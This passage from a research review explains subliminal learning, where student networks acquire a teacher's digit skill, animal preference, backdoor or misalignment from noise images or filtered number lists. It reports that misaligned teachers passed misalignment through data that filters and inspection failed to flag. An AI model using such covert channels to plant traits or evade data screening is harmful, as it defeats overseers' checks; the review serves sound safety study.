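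That student needed 90,000 sequences and the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Passing the backdoor through sampled numbers alone took 4.5 million sequences, 1,500 times as many as Mansurov and colleagues used. It also required a teacher that the researchers had modified in a different way.

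## A digit classifier learned from noise images and unused outputs

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), the paper that named the effect, reports that a student learned to classify handwritten digits without training on any digit images or on its teacher's ten digit scores. The student trained only on images of random noise, matching a few extra outputs that the teacher's training had ignored. It therefore lacked the direct signal that students of backdoored teachers received from the teacher's category probabilities. The trait here is a skill, but the network is small enough to train hundreds of times and to analyze with a few lines of algebra.

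### The experiment

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds. Each run has five steps:

1. Create a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs are the digit logits and three are auxiliary outputs, which have no assigned meaning. Copy the network, so that teacher and student start from the same random weights.
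2. Train the teacher for five epochs on 50,000 labeled MNIST digits, with a loss that depends only on the ten digit logits.
3. Generate 60,000 images in which every pixel is an independent, uniformly random number.
4. Train the student for five epochs to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on the noise images. The loss is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities over those three outputs.
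5. Test the student on 10,000 real digits, using its ten digit logits.

The students averaged 55.28% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The standard deviation was 10.48 points, and runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%.

The auxiliary outputs contain information about the teacher's training because they are computed from the same 256 hidden units as the digit outputs. Suppose one auxiliary output is h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are two hidden units, and training on digits changes their activations on a noise image from (1, 2) to (3, 2). The auxiliary output changes from −1 to 1, although nobody trained it. The student's activations are still (1, 2), so training it to match the new value has to change its hidden layers or the weights of the auxiliary output.

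Cloud and colleagues compare the result with Hinton and colleagues' student, which recognized 3s without training on any. But that student learned from real images of the other digits and from all ten of the teacher's digit outputs.

### Too few numbers to determine the network

Adding the same constant to every input of a softmax does not change its output, so the three auxiliary logits provide only two independent numbers per image. The 60,000 noise images provide 120,000 numbers, and repeating them for five epochs adds no more. The network has 270,093 weights and biases: 200,960 in the first hidden layer, 65,792 in the second and 3,341 in the output layer. Even if the student matched every target exactly, at least 150,000 directions in weight space would remain undetermined.

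The noise data alone therefore can't determine which network produced it, and the remaining information has to come from the shared initialization. As in the linear example, the student keeps its starting value in every direction that the inputs don't constrain. This does little harm if the teacher started from the same value and has not moved far from it.

A larger set of noise images and outputs reveals much more of the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, mainly study quantum models but also ran the experiment on an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 units and six auxiliary outputs. The network had 102,544 weights, and 102,400 noise images gave about five times that many free numbers. They calculated that, to a first approximation, 93% of the teacher's movement in the direction that improves digit accuracy could be reconstructed from the auxiliary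 outputs. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's. The share is probably lower with 120,000 numbers for 270,093 weights.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs. Zhang and Chen explain the theorem with the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Each noise image has its own table, with three rows for the three auxiliary outputs and 270,093 columns for the weights.

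Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the teacher's change during training, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. With a squared-error loss, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Δ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from those of the starting network by about JΔ.
2. The student is still at θ₀, so JΔ is also the amount by which its outputs are wrong. The loss is half the average of ‖JΔ‖² over the noise images.
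3. Gradient descent with step size ε changes the student's weights by

   s = ε · E[JᵀJ] Δ

   where E is the average over noise images.
4. The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's change is

   Δ · s = ε · E[ΔᵀJᵀJΔ] = ε · E‖JΔ‖²

Because an average of squares can't be negative, the student's step has a component in the direction the teacher moved, unless JΔ is zero on every noise image, in which case the step is at right angles to that direction.

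In the linear example, the teacher's weights are (2, −1). Suppose the teacher and student both started at (0, 0). On the input (1, 1), J is (1, 1) and JΔ is 2 − 1 = 1. The student's step is ε · (1, 1), and its inner product with (2, −1) is ε, which matches the formula. If the student starts at (0, 5), it outputs 5 where the teacher outputs 1, so its step is −4ε · (1, 1) and the inner product is −4ε. This step still brings the student closer to the teacher, but it goes against the direction in which the teacher learned.

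Kitkana and Arora used the KL loss instead of squared error. According to the general formula in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), this replaces ‖JΔ‖² with the variance of the entries of JΔ, weighted by the student's probabilities. Like ‖JΔ‖², the variance can't be negative. It is zero when all the auxiliary logits shift by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

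The theorem is about weights, and connecting it to digit classification takes a further argument. If the teacher took a single gradient step on its digit loss, Δ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. A student step with a positive component along Δ then lowers the student's digit loss too, even though it trains without digits or labels. A real teacher takes hundreds of steps, so its total weight change does not line up exactly with the initial gradient.

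The guarantee also covers only the student's first step, when the outputs are still almost linear in the weights. It puts no lower bound on the inner product, so the student may improve little or not at all.

Zhang and Chen found that a student can learn little from its teacher even when both start from the same network. They trained a network on both MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, then trained a teacher from it with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the same original network and was trained to match only the teacher's ten digit logits on real digits. With a hidden layer of four units, the student swapped trousers and sandals about 41% as often as its teacher did, and this percentage fell with wider layers. In two small convolutional networks, the student picked up essentially none of the swap. Digit outputs contain little information about a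 change in how the network classifies clothing, whereas auxiliary outputs on noise contain most of what it learned about digits.

### From one step to many

Kitkana and Arora's student made about 295 updates. At each one, they compared the gradient of the distillation loss on noise with the gradient of the digit loss on 10,000 real digits that neither model had trained on. The gradients' inner product was positive on 78.1% of steps, so most updates also tended to improve the student's digit accuracy. The average cosine between the gradients was only 0.0075, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

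The average cosine of 0.0075 is small, but it is about four times what chance would typically produce. Two random directions among 270,093 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The measured cosine also has a consistent sign, so the small contributions in that direction add up over many steps, while the rest partly cancel. The digit loss fell fastest early in training, when the cosine was highest.

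To test whether the alignment causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Let g be the distillation gradient and t the digit gradient. Whenever g · t was positive, they replaced g with

g − (g · t / ‖t‖²) t

which is at right angles to t. At the average cosine, this removes a component less than 1% as long as the gradient. Accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, yet the student matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs as well as before. Many weight changes fit the auxiliary outputs equally well, and only some of them improve digit classification.

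The intervention left the gradient unchanged on steps that made digit classification worse. The digit loss rose markedly as a result, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from harmful steps that were no longer offset by helpful ones. Removing the component on every step would be a cleaner test.

Weakening the alignment did not stop the transfer. Liminal training, which had reduced the transfer of traits in small language models, adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the starting model's. Kitkana and Arora applied the penalty to the auxiliary outputs at full strength for the first epoch, then reduced it steadily to zero. The alignment fell during the first epoch, but the student learned the digits as the penalty faded and finished at 48.97% accuracy.

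Madl found that the student's first update predicts much of its final accuracy. His measure, coverage, is the cosine between that update and the teacher's total change, and it can be computed before training the student. In the same kind of network, the rank correlation between coverage and the student's final accuracy was about 0.95, while the size of the update was a poor predictor. The linear approximation behind the theorem gave coverage to within 1% for teachers trained for one to ten epochs.

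The approximation fails for teachers that move far enough from their starting weights. When Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy first rose with the teacher's and then fell. A larger change in the teacher gives a stronger signal at first. Beyond some distance, the Jacobian at the starting weights no longer describes the teacher's outputs, and the student can match them by moving in directions unrelated to digits.

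### The kernel account

The theorem compares directions in weight space. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead study effects between outputs, namely how a student update on a noise image changes the digit logits on a real image. This change depends on a kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly learning on one input changes the network's response to another.

Let x be a digit and u a noise image. Two sets of weights read the last hidden layer, W_z for the digit logits and W_h for the auxiliary outputs, which Li and colleagues call ghost outputs. K is the kernel between x and u for the hidden layer itself. If the teacher takes one step on x and the student one step on u, the student's digit logits on x change by approximately

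Δz ≈ c · M Mᵀ r, with M = W_z K W_hᵀ

Here c is a positive constant, the product of the two step sizes, and r is the correct label minus the network's probabilities, which is the direction that improves the answer on x. Mᵀr is proportional to the change that the teacher's step on the digit makes in the auxiliary outputs on the noise image. Multiplying by M gives the effect on the student's digit logits of correcting the student on the noise image. The inner product of r with Δz is c‖Mᵀr‖², again a square.

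Suppose there are two categories and one auxiliary output, with M = (0.3, −0.1) and r = (0.5, −0.5). The trace is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. A student that starts from the teacher's weights has the same M, so its logits change by c · (0.06, −0.02), which favors the correct category. If the student started from other weights and its M were (−0.2, 0.1), the same trace would change its logits by c · (−0.04, 0.02), which favors the wrong category.

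Li and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. The teacher scored about 96%, and the students learned from Gaussian noise with a squared-error loss.

| Student | Digit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.16 |
| Same start, no distillation | 8.37 |
| Different start | 9.52 |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output weights train | 8.37 |
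| Same start, only the hidden layer trains | 73.11 |

Almost all of the transfer therefore happens through the hidden layer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes trait transfer in language models to a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations. A layer's biases also add a fixed amount to its activations, but a digit student that trained only its biases stayed near 10%. The student needs to change its weight matrices, so the steering-vector explanation does not cover this case.

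The number of auxiliary outputs limits how much information about the teacher's change reaches the student. The matrix W_hᵀW_h in the middle of the product has a rank no higher than the number of auxiliary outputs, so with one output, each noise image carries information about the teacher's change along only one direction of the hidden layer. With many random outputs, W_hᵀW_h approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the student receives information about all directions. Accuracy rose sharply between one and ten outputs and then leveled off at about 83%.

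The choice of inputs affects the student through K. If learning on u has no effect on the network's response to x, K is zero and nothing transfers from u to x. Li and colleagues argue that random noise excites all parts of the hidden layer, while structured images excite only some. In their experiment, students trained on uniform or Gaussian noise did best, those trained on real MNIST digits did worse, and those trained on digits with shuffled pixels or a constant gray image did worse still. In contrast, students that match the teacher's digit outputs learn better from real digits than from noise.

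The explanation is incomplete for real digits, since learning on one digit should considerably affect the response to others. Digits may resemble one another so closely that thousands of them constrain the hidden layer less than the same number of noise images. Breadth doesn't explain the whole ranking of inputs either, because shuffling removed the digits' shapes but made them worse inputs.

Li and colleagues extend the formula to many steps by splitting the student's change into three parts. The first keeps the form M Mᵀ and always helps, the second comes from the drift of the weights during training, and the third comes from the teacher's steps on other images. They assume without proof that the last two are noise that averages out, and their measurements are consistent with this. Over 1,500 steps, the student's changes in digit logits pointed weakly but persistently in the right direction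 when it started from the same weights as the teacher, and in no particular direction when it started from different ones.

### Matching output heads

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) argue that teacher and student do not need the same starting weights in every layer. They distinguish the hidden layers from two output heads, which are the sets of weights that turn the last hidden layer into outputs. The class head produces the ten digit logits, and the auxiliary head produces the unused logits.

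Their network had the same two hidden layers of 256 units but ten auxiliary outputs. The student learned from 300,000 noise images with a squared-error loss. They gave parts of the student new random weights before distillation, varied the number of auxiliary outputs, and averaged the results over 20 seeds.

| Part of the student with new random weights | Effect on digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's with enough auxiliary outputs |
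| One or both hidden layers | Lower, but recovers with many auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Class head | Chance, whatever the number of auxiliary outputs |

The class head has to match because distillation never trains it. Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with an independent random class head averages exactly 10% accuracy, however well its hidden layers copy the teacher's. Even if the hidden layers separate the ten digits perfectly, a random class head attaches the ten labels to the ten groups in random order, so on average one group gets the right label. Individual students can exceed 20% by luck.

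The student's class head stays at its starting values while the teacher's head trains, but the two mostly stay aligned. The ten rows of a random class head are nearly at right angles to one another in 256 dimensions. Early in training, the teacher's activations for each digit move along the matching row, because the gradient does little to rotate the rows.

A student with different hidden layers learns by matching the outputs that the shared auxiliary head computes from the teacher's last hidden layer. Each output fixes the 256-dimensional activations along one direction, so m outputs capture roughly m/256 of the signal that separates the digits, or about 4% with 10 outputs and 20% with 50. With more than 256 outputs, a student that matches them all also matches the teacher's entire last hidden layer on those inputs.

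Brockers and colleagues tested this with 500 auxiliary outputs and 5 million noise images. The student's hidden layers started from their own random weights, but both of its heads were the same as the teacher's. The researchers froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head to prevent drift. The student reached 96.82% accuracy and the teacher 96.86%, a difference within the margin of error.

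The student need not have the teacher's architecture either. Students with one hidden layer fewer or more scored above chance, as did a convolutional network with about as many weights as its teacher, but all were far less accurate than the teacher. The convolutional student learned better from smooth, cloud-like noise than from independent pixels, much as scaled and rotated noise worked better in the earlier image experiments. Very narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and very wide ones overfitted the noise. On EMNIST, the student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's as the number of categories rose to 47.

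Starting the teacher and student from identical weights did not guarantee transfer. When the researchers widened the last hidden layer of both networks far beyond 256 units, the teacher remained accurate but the student's accuracy collapsed. This happened mainly because noisy gradients turned the student's auxiliary head away from the teacher's. Freezing that head made the decline much slower.

Li and colleagues' limit, derived from the number of auxiliary outputs, applies to each noise image separately, and different images can reveal different directions. With a shared initialization and one auxiliary output, Brockers and colleagues reached 82.9% accuracy by using enough noise images, though accuracy declined when they added more. With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, accuracy never rose above about 29%, however many auxiliary outputs they used.

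### Whether the results conflict

The measurements agree where they overlap, but the interpretations differ. Li and colleagues call shared initialization a strict prerequisite because a student with a different initialization scored 9.52%. That student started with different weights from its teacher in every layer, including the class head, so the proof by Brockers and colleagues predicts that it would score 10% on average whatever its hidden layers had learned. This result therefore isn't evidence that the hidden layers need a shared initialization. Brockers and colleagues varied the initialization of the hidden layers separately and found that it doesn't have to match the teacher's.

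This does not contradict the theorem of Cloud and colleagues. The theorem guarantees the direction of the first step when the networks share a start, but it does not rule out transfer between networks that start differently.

The claim that a shared start is unnecessary also needs a qualification, because the matching heads in these experiments are themselves shared starting weights, about 5,000 of the network's 271,892. If two teams built digit classifiers independently, their class heads would be unrelated, and a student from one team would learn nothing usable from the other's auxiliary outputs. The original condition is therefore right for independent networks but too narrow for a student that reuses its teacher's output weights with new hidden layers.

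The best students in the two lines of work probably learn in different ways. Kitkana and Arora's student has fewer numbers to match than weights to set. It compensates by starting from the teacher's initial weights and moving slightly in the teacher's direction. The student that reached 96.82% did not start from those weights, but it had 5 million images and, in effect, all 256 activations of the teacher's last hidden layer for each one. This is close to ordinary data-free distillation on noise, except that the student matches the activations that feed the digit outputs instead of the outputs themselves.

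However, counting numbers does not cleanly separate the two cases. The standard set-up of Brockers and colleagues already supplies 3 million numbers for 271,892 weights, and randomizing the hidden layers still lowered accuracy there. Many of those numbers are redundant, and 300 updates are too few to use them all. In their theoretical analysis, Brockers and colleagues conclude that good accuracy requires both similar starting weights and a shared auxiliary head, but their own best result contradicts this. With a shared start, the student seems to need less noise and fewer outputs. Applying Kitkana and Arora's projection to students with random hidden layers would show whether gradient alignment matters for them too.

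A language model has no separate auxiliary head, because the same output layer produces both the tokens that express a trait and the tokens that don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that animal preferences could pass between small language models with different starting weights, but much more weakly than between copies of the same model.

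## Traits passed between language models through number sequences

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a noise image is a list of arbitrary numbers. In Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, a teacher model with some trait writes such lists, and a student model trained on them acquires the trait.

### The owl experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. Each run has five steps:

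1. Give a copy of the base model a trait. The simplest way is a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Fine-tuning the copy also works.
2. Ask this teacher to continue short lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid ones remain.
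4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on these lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

Cloud and colleagues' study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student model made from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named its teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favorite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists can change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's trait.

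Harmful behavior passed in the same way. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment. Students of this teacher became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

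Cloud and colleagues then looked for hidden references to the traits. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could infer the trait. None of these methods worked reliably.

Changing the student's base model was a stronger test of whether the numbers carried general information about owls, which any capable model should be able to learn. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to students based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The preference also failed to transfer between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). This fits the one-step theorem, which requires teacher and student to start from the same weights.

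### Full probabilities and sampled numbers

The students in this experiment trained on hard labels, the numbers the teacher wrote. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, 2026) point out that transfer would be much less surprising if the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position, including "owl" in the middle of a list of numbers. Suppose the owl prompt raises that probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Almost no sampled list would contain the word, but a student that matches the full probabilities would learn the increase directly, as the students of backdoored image classifiers did.

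Tang and colleagues measured how much this direct signal contributes. To make a teacher, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on documents that present bears as people's favorite animal. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, a filter removed texts that mentioned bears, and the student then trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the rest. The teacher put bear-related tokens among its ten most likely choices more than a hundred times as often as the original model did.

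Tang and colleagues then restricted the loss to those ten choices and excluded 43 tokens that name animals. Transfer fell sharply. Some remained when teacher and student shared a base model, but almost none did from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer through full probabilities is therefore ordinary imitation of the teacher's predictions about bears.

This also explains why the base model matters less with full probabilities. In that setting, the bear preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. A raised probability for "bear" has the same meaning for any student whose vocabulary contains the word, but a slightly unusual choice of number has no such shared meaning, so the hard-label result needs another explanation.

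### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation, which Hadley and Gultepe summarize in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). A language model computes each token's logit by comparing the model's last hidden layer with that token's direction. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Zur and colleagues call tokens with overlapping directions "entangled", such as "owl" and "087".

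Suppose the hidden layer has two dimensions, the direction for "owl" is (1, 0), and the direction for "087" is (0.3, 0.95). A system prompt that moves the hidden layer by (1, 0) raises the logit of "owl" by 1 and that of "087" by 0.3, so the teacher writes "087" more often. Training the student to write "087" moves its hidden layer along (0.3, 0.95), which raises the logit of "owl" by 0.3.

Schrodi and colleagues argue that transfer doesn't need this mechanism. In their experiments, traits passed without entangled tokens and without small probability shifts leaking out through random sampling. Nief and colleagues' results support the second point. Their cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely number. Under that rule, raising the probability of 087 from 0.1% to 0.2% would change nothing in the data. (Their eagle preference transferred better with more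 random sampling, so the best setting depends on the trait.)

Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested entanglement more directly in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. To find the ten numbers most entangled with each trait, they told a model that it loved a particular number, such as 87, and measured how often it named each animal, color, city or tree as its favorite. They then calculated how much information those ten numbers contained about the teacher's trait. Among students trained on sampled numbers, this quantity was almost unrelated to which traits the students acquired, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.06.

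Schrodi and colleagues instead trace the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. Suppose a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats continue the same list of numbers. At most positions both would write the same number, which gives little information about the teacher. At one position, the owl teacher would write 412 and the cat teacher 418. When the researchers removed the divergence tokens from the student's loss, the trait mostly failed to transfer. They also found that fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough to pass the trait on.

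Under their account, the effect depends on context, because what a teacher would write next depends on the text before it. Small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed transfer. Both Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, which preserves how often each number occurs but destroys the order. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Google's open Gemma models.

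The order of the numbers matters less in some smaller models. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased Pythia teacher's lists. They then took lists written by the original model and replaced every number with an independent random draw from those frequencies. The new lists kept none of the teacher's ordering but still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer. In OLMo-1B, the same procedure kept only 5% to 36%, so no single feature of the lists seems to explain transfer in every model.

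### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the numbers

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show why lists of sampled numbers can identify a trait at all. Let s* be the teacher's system prompt. Keep the model's weights fixed and ask which other system prompt s would best predict the teacher's answers. With unlimited data, the average loss is

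L(s) = H + average over x of KL( p(·|x, s*) ‖ p(·|x, s) )

Here x is a request to continue a list, p(·|x, s) is the model's distribution over answers to x under prompt s, and H is a constant that reflects the randomness of the teacher's answers. The KL term is zero when s = s* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt, so in theory the numbers determine the prompt.

For real lists from Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's own prompt, 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.523 with an empty one. Hu and colleagues built a method that searches for the best prompt in three steps:

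1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and optimize them by gradient descent to predict the numbers.
2. Ask the same model to write out its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words.
3. Build the text sentence by sentence, each time keeping the four versions that best predict the numbers.

In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt found using gradients from the model that wrote the numbers named the right animal. One prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, a newer language model, read examples and proposed prompts over many rounds but never named the animal.

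The method also recovered the animal from datasets that had produced no transfer in students, including lists written by Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, two of Meta's open models. Hu and colleagues infer that transfer often fails at the student's training stage, because ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to learn what amounts to a new system prompt. To make this learning easier, they tried appending 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing and, separately, training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each change strengthened transfer and produced it in the Llama students.

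### Noise or meaning

Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between a trait and the teacher's numbers has any meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Alternatively, the link could be an accident of the weights, which happens to be the same in teacher and student. To separate these possibilities, they added noise to each weight matrix W:

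W ← W + σ · std(W) · ε

Here std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries, ε is Gaussian noise, and σ was 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, σ = 0.10 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. The teacher and student both started from the same noisy copy of the model. The noise should weaken transfer if transfer depends on learned associations, which the noise would obscure, but strengthen it if transfer depends on accidental links, because the noise would add more of them.

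The student's change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds. The noise alone barely changed which animals the models preferred. This supports the accidental account, but Hadley and Gultepe tested only one version of the experiment and say their result doesn't prove that noise is the cause in the original models. They could, for instance, have given the teacher and student different noise, which should stop accidental links from helping because the two models would no longer share them.

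They describe the teacher as nearly a random mapping from prompts to numbers, so that prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar data. Zhao and Zhong's results count against this part of the account. They trained students on data from 30 teachers in each category, such as 30 colors, and measured how much each student's probability of every answer changed. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, the measure is

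SL(z, z′) = average over questions of ln( p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) )

Suppose a teacher model prefers emerald, and its student answers "emerald" 0.3% of the time instead of 0.1% and "green" 8% of the time instead of 2%. Green then gains more than emerald in log-probability (ln 4 ≈ 1.39 versus ln 3 ≈ 1.10). Zhao and Zhong found that some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 of 900 cases, and in 508 of those, an answer from the same group (such as another green shade) did. Related answers gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 conditions, which covered five models and several kinds of data, including chemical symbols and computer code.

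The teachers' numbers showed the same grouping. Prompts for related traits shifted the probabilities of the numbers 00 to 99 in similar ways. This similarity predicted which traits transferred, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.63 for students trained on sampled numbers. The two findings are compatible if the choice of number is arbitrary but similar prompts lead to similar choices.

What a student learns can also depend on how its teacher acquired the trait. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers a system prompt and others a steering vector. They made the vector for cats by asking the model to describe cats, recording its activations in one layer, and subtracting the average for 55 animals. Students of steered teachers reproduced the vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of prompted teachers did not, though they acquired the animal preference at least as strongly.

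The researchers then froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the numbers. This worked with data from steered teachers but not with data from prompted ones, so steering vectors don't seem to explain trait transfer from the prompted teachers in these two models.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments don't change all the student's weights. They use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

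W = W₀ + (α/r) · B A

The rank r is the number of columns of B and rows of A, and α scales the change. A rank-8 change to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 16,000 weights, compared with a million in the matrix itself. Nief and colleagues varied the rank in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often, in percent, the students named their teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
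|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

Each preference was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank and weak or absent at the highest. The preferences disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. A student can fit the numbers by memorizing their distribution or by adopting the preference that produced them, and the researchers suggest that only some ranks lead the student to adopt the preference.

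The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. Students trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen, named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt and 12.9% of the time with an empty one. When a prompt naming ChatGPT replaced the default in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9% at rank 8, but it fell to 0.9% when these students were tested with the Qwen prompt. A prompt of nonsense sentences left the wolf preference near its starting level but raised the eagle preference to as much as 46.2%, so there is no simple rule for which prompts allow a preference to transfer.

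Nief and colleagues switched the changes made by training on and off at individual tokens to find where the preference was stored. Switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect, and switching them off only there removed most of it. With an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of messages. The student seems to attach the trait to whatever text is always present in training, which is probably why the trait disappears when that text changes.

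A reply on an online forum disputes the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, but with their choice of α = r, the best learning rate depends on the rank, and low ranks need larger steps. In the reply's experiments, which tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, low ranks passed on the cat preference even with 10,000 examples, while high ranks and full fine-tuning did not. With 250,000 examples every rank transferred the trait, and full fine-tuning caught up at around a million.

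The variety of the data mattered more than the length of training. Forty passes through 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes through 25,800. This fits the divergence-token explanation, since repeated examples contain the same few decisive positions. Nief and colleagues had likewise found that results depended far more on which lists the teacher happened to write than on the random seed used to train the student.

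Tang and colleagues independently obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. This contradicts the strong claim that the effect is specific to LoRA, though LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce with small datasets. The reply did not test the separate finding that the effect depends on the system prompt.

Results on Llama 3.1 8B vary widely with the training recipe. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer, and Hu and colleagues found very little with the standard recipe. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of prompted teachers named the target animal nearly 100% of the time. They used three times as many examples as the other two teams and tuned their settings for the model, but did not test which of these differences mattered.

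Counting answers can also miss a trait that is forming. In one run of the forum experiments, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the word didn't appear in sampled answers for the first thousand steps. The sampling method drops unlikely words, so a preference can grow long before it affects any answer.

### Students with a different base model

"Shared initialization" can mean two things for a language model. In the one-step theorem, it means that the teacher and student start distillation from the same weights, which for a language model are those of the same finished base model. It can also mean that two base models started from the same random weights but then differed in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of the second kind, using numbers sampled from the teacher.

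A student counted as a clear case of transfer only if its probability for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The table shows how many students passed this test and, for those that did, the median gain in probability over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Clear cases (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different order of pretraining data | 47 | 6.0 |
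| Pythia, different random start, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random start, different pretraining data | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different random start, same pretraining data | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models that don't share a base model, but transfer is by far the strongest when they do. Sharing only the original random weights helped in Pythia and made little difference in OLMo. The small gains in the other rows were well above chance. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The models were also small and not trained as chat assistants, so the effect sizes may not carry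 over to commercial models.

Swapping which of two models was the teacher could also change the size of the effect considerably. Tang and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160M from several stages of its pretraining and found that the version after 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student. Later versions learned more from its numbers than a student starting from the same version did. A failed transfer between two models therefore doesn't show that either would fail when paired with a different model, and Cloud and colleagues' negative results covered only a few pairs.

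The weak transfer between models with different random starts and different pretraining data means that Hadley and Gultepe's account needs some adjustment. If the links between traits and numbers were purely accidental, these models should not share them. The transfer suggests that similar training produces a few of the same links, or that some of the links have a meaning.

### Transfer between model families through ordinary text

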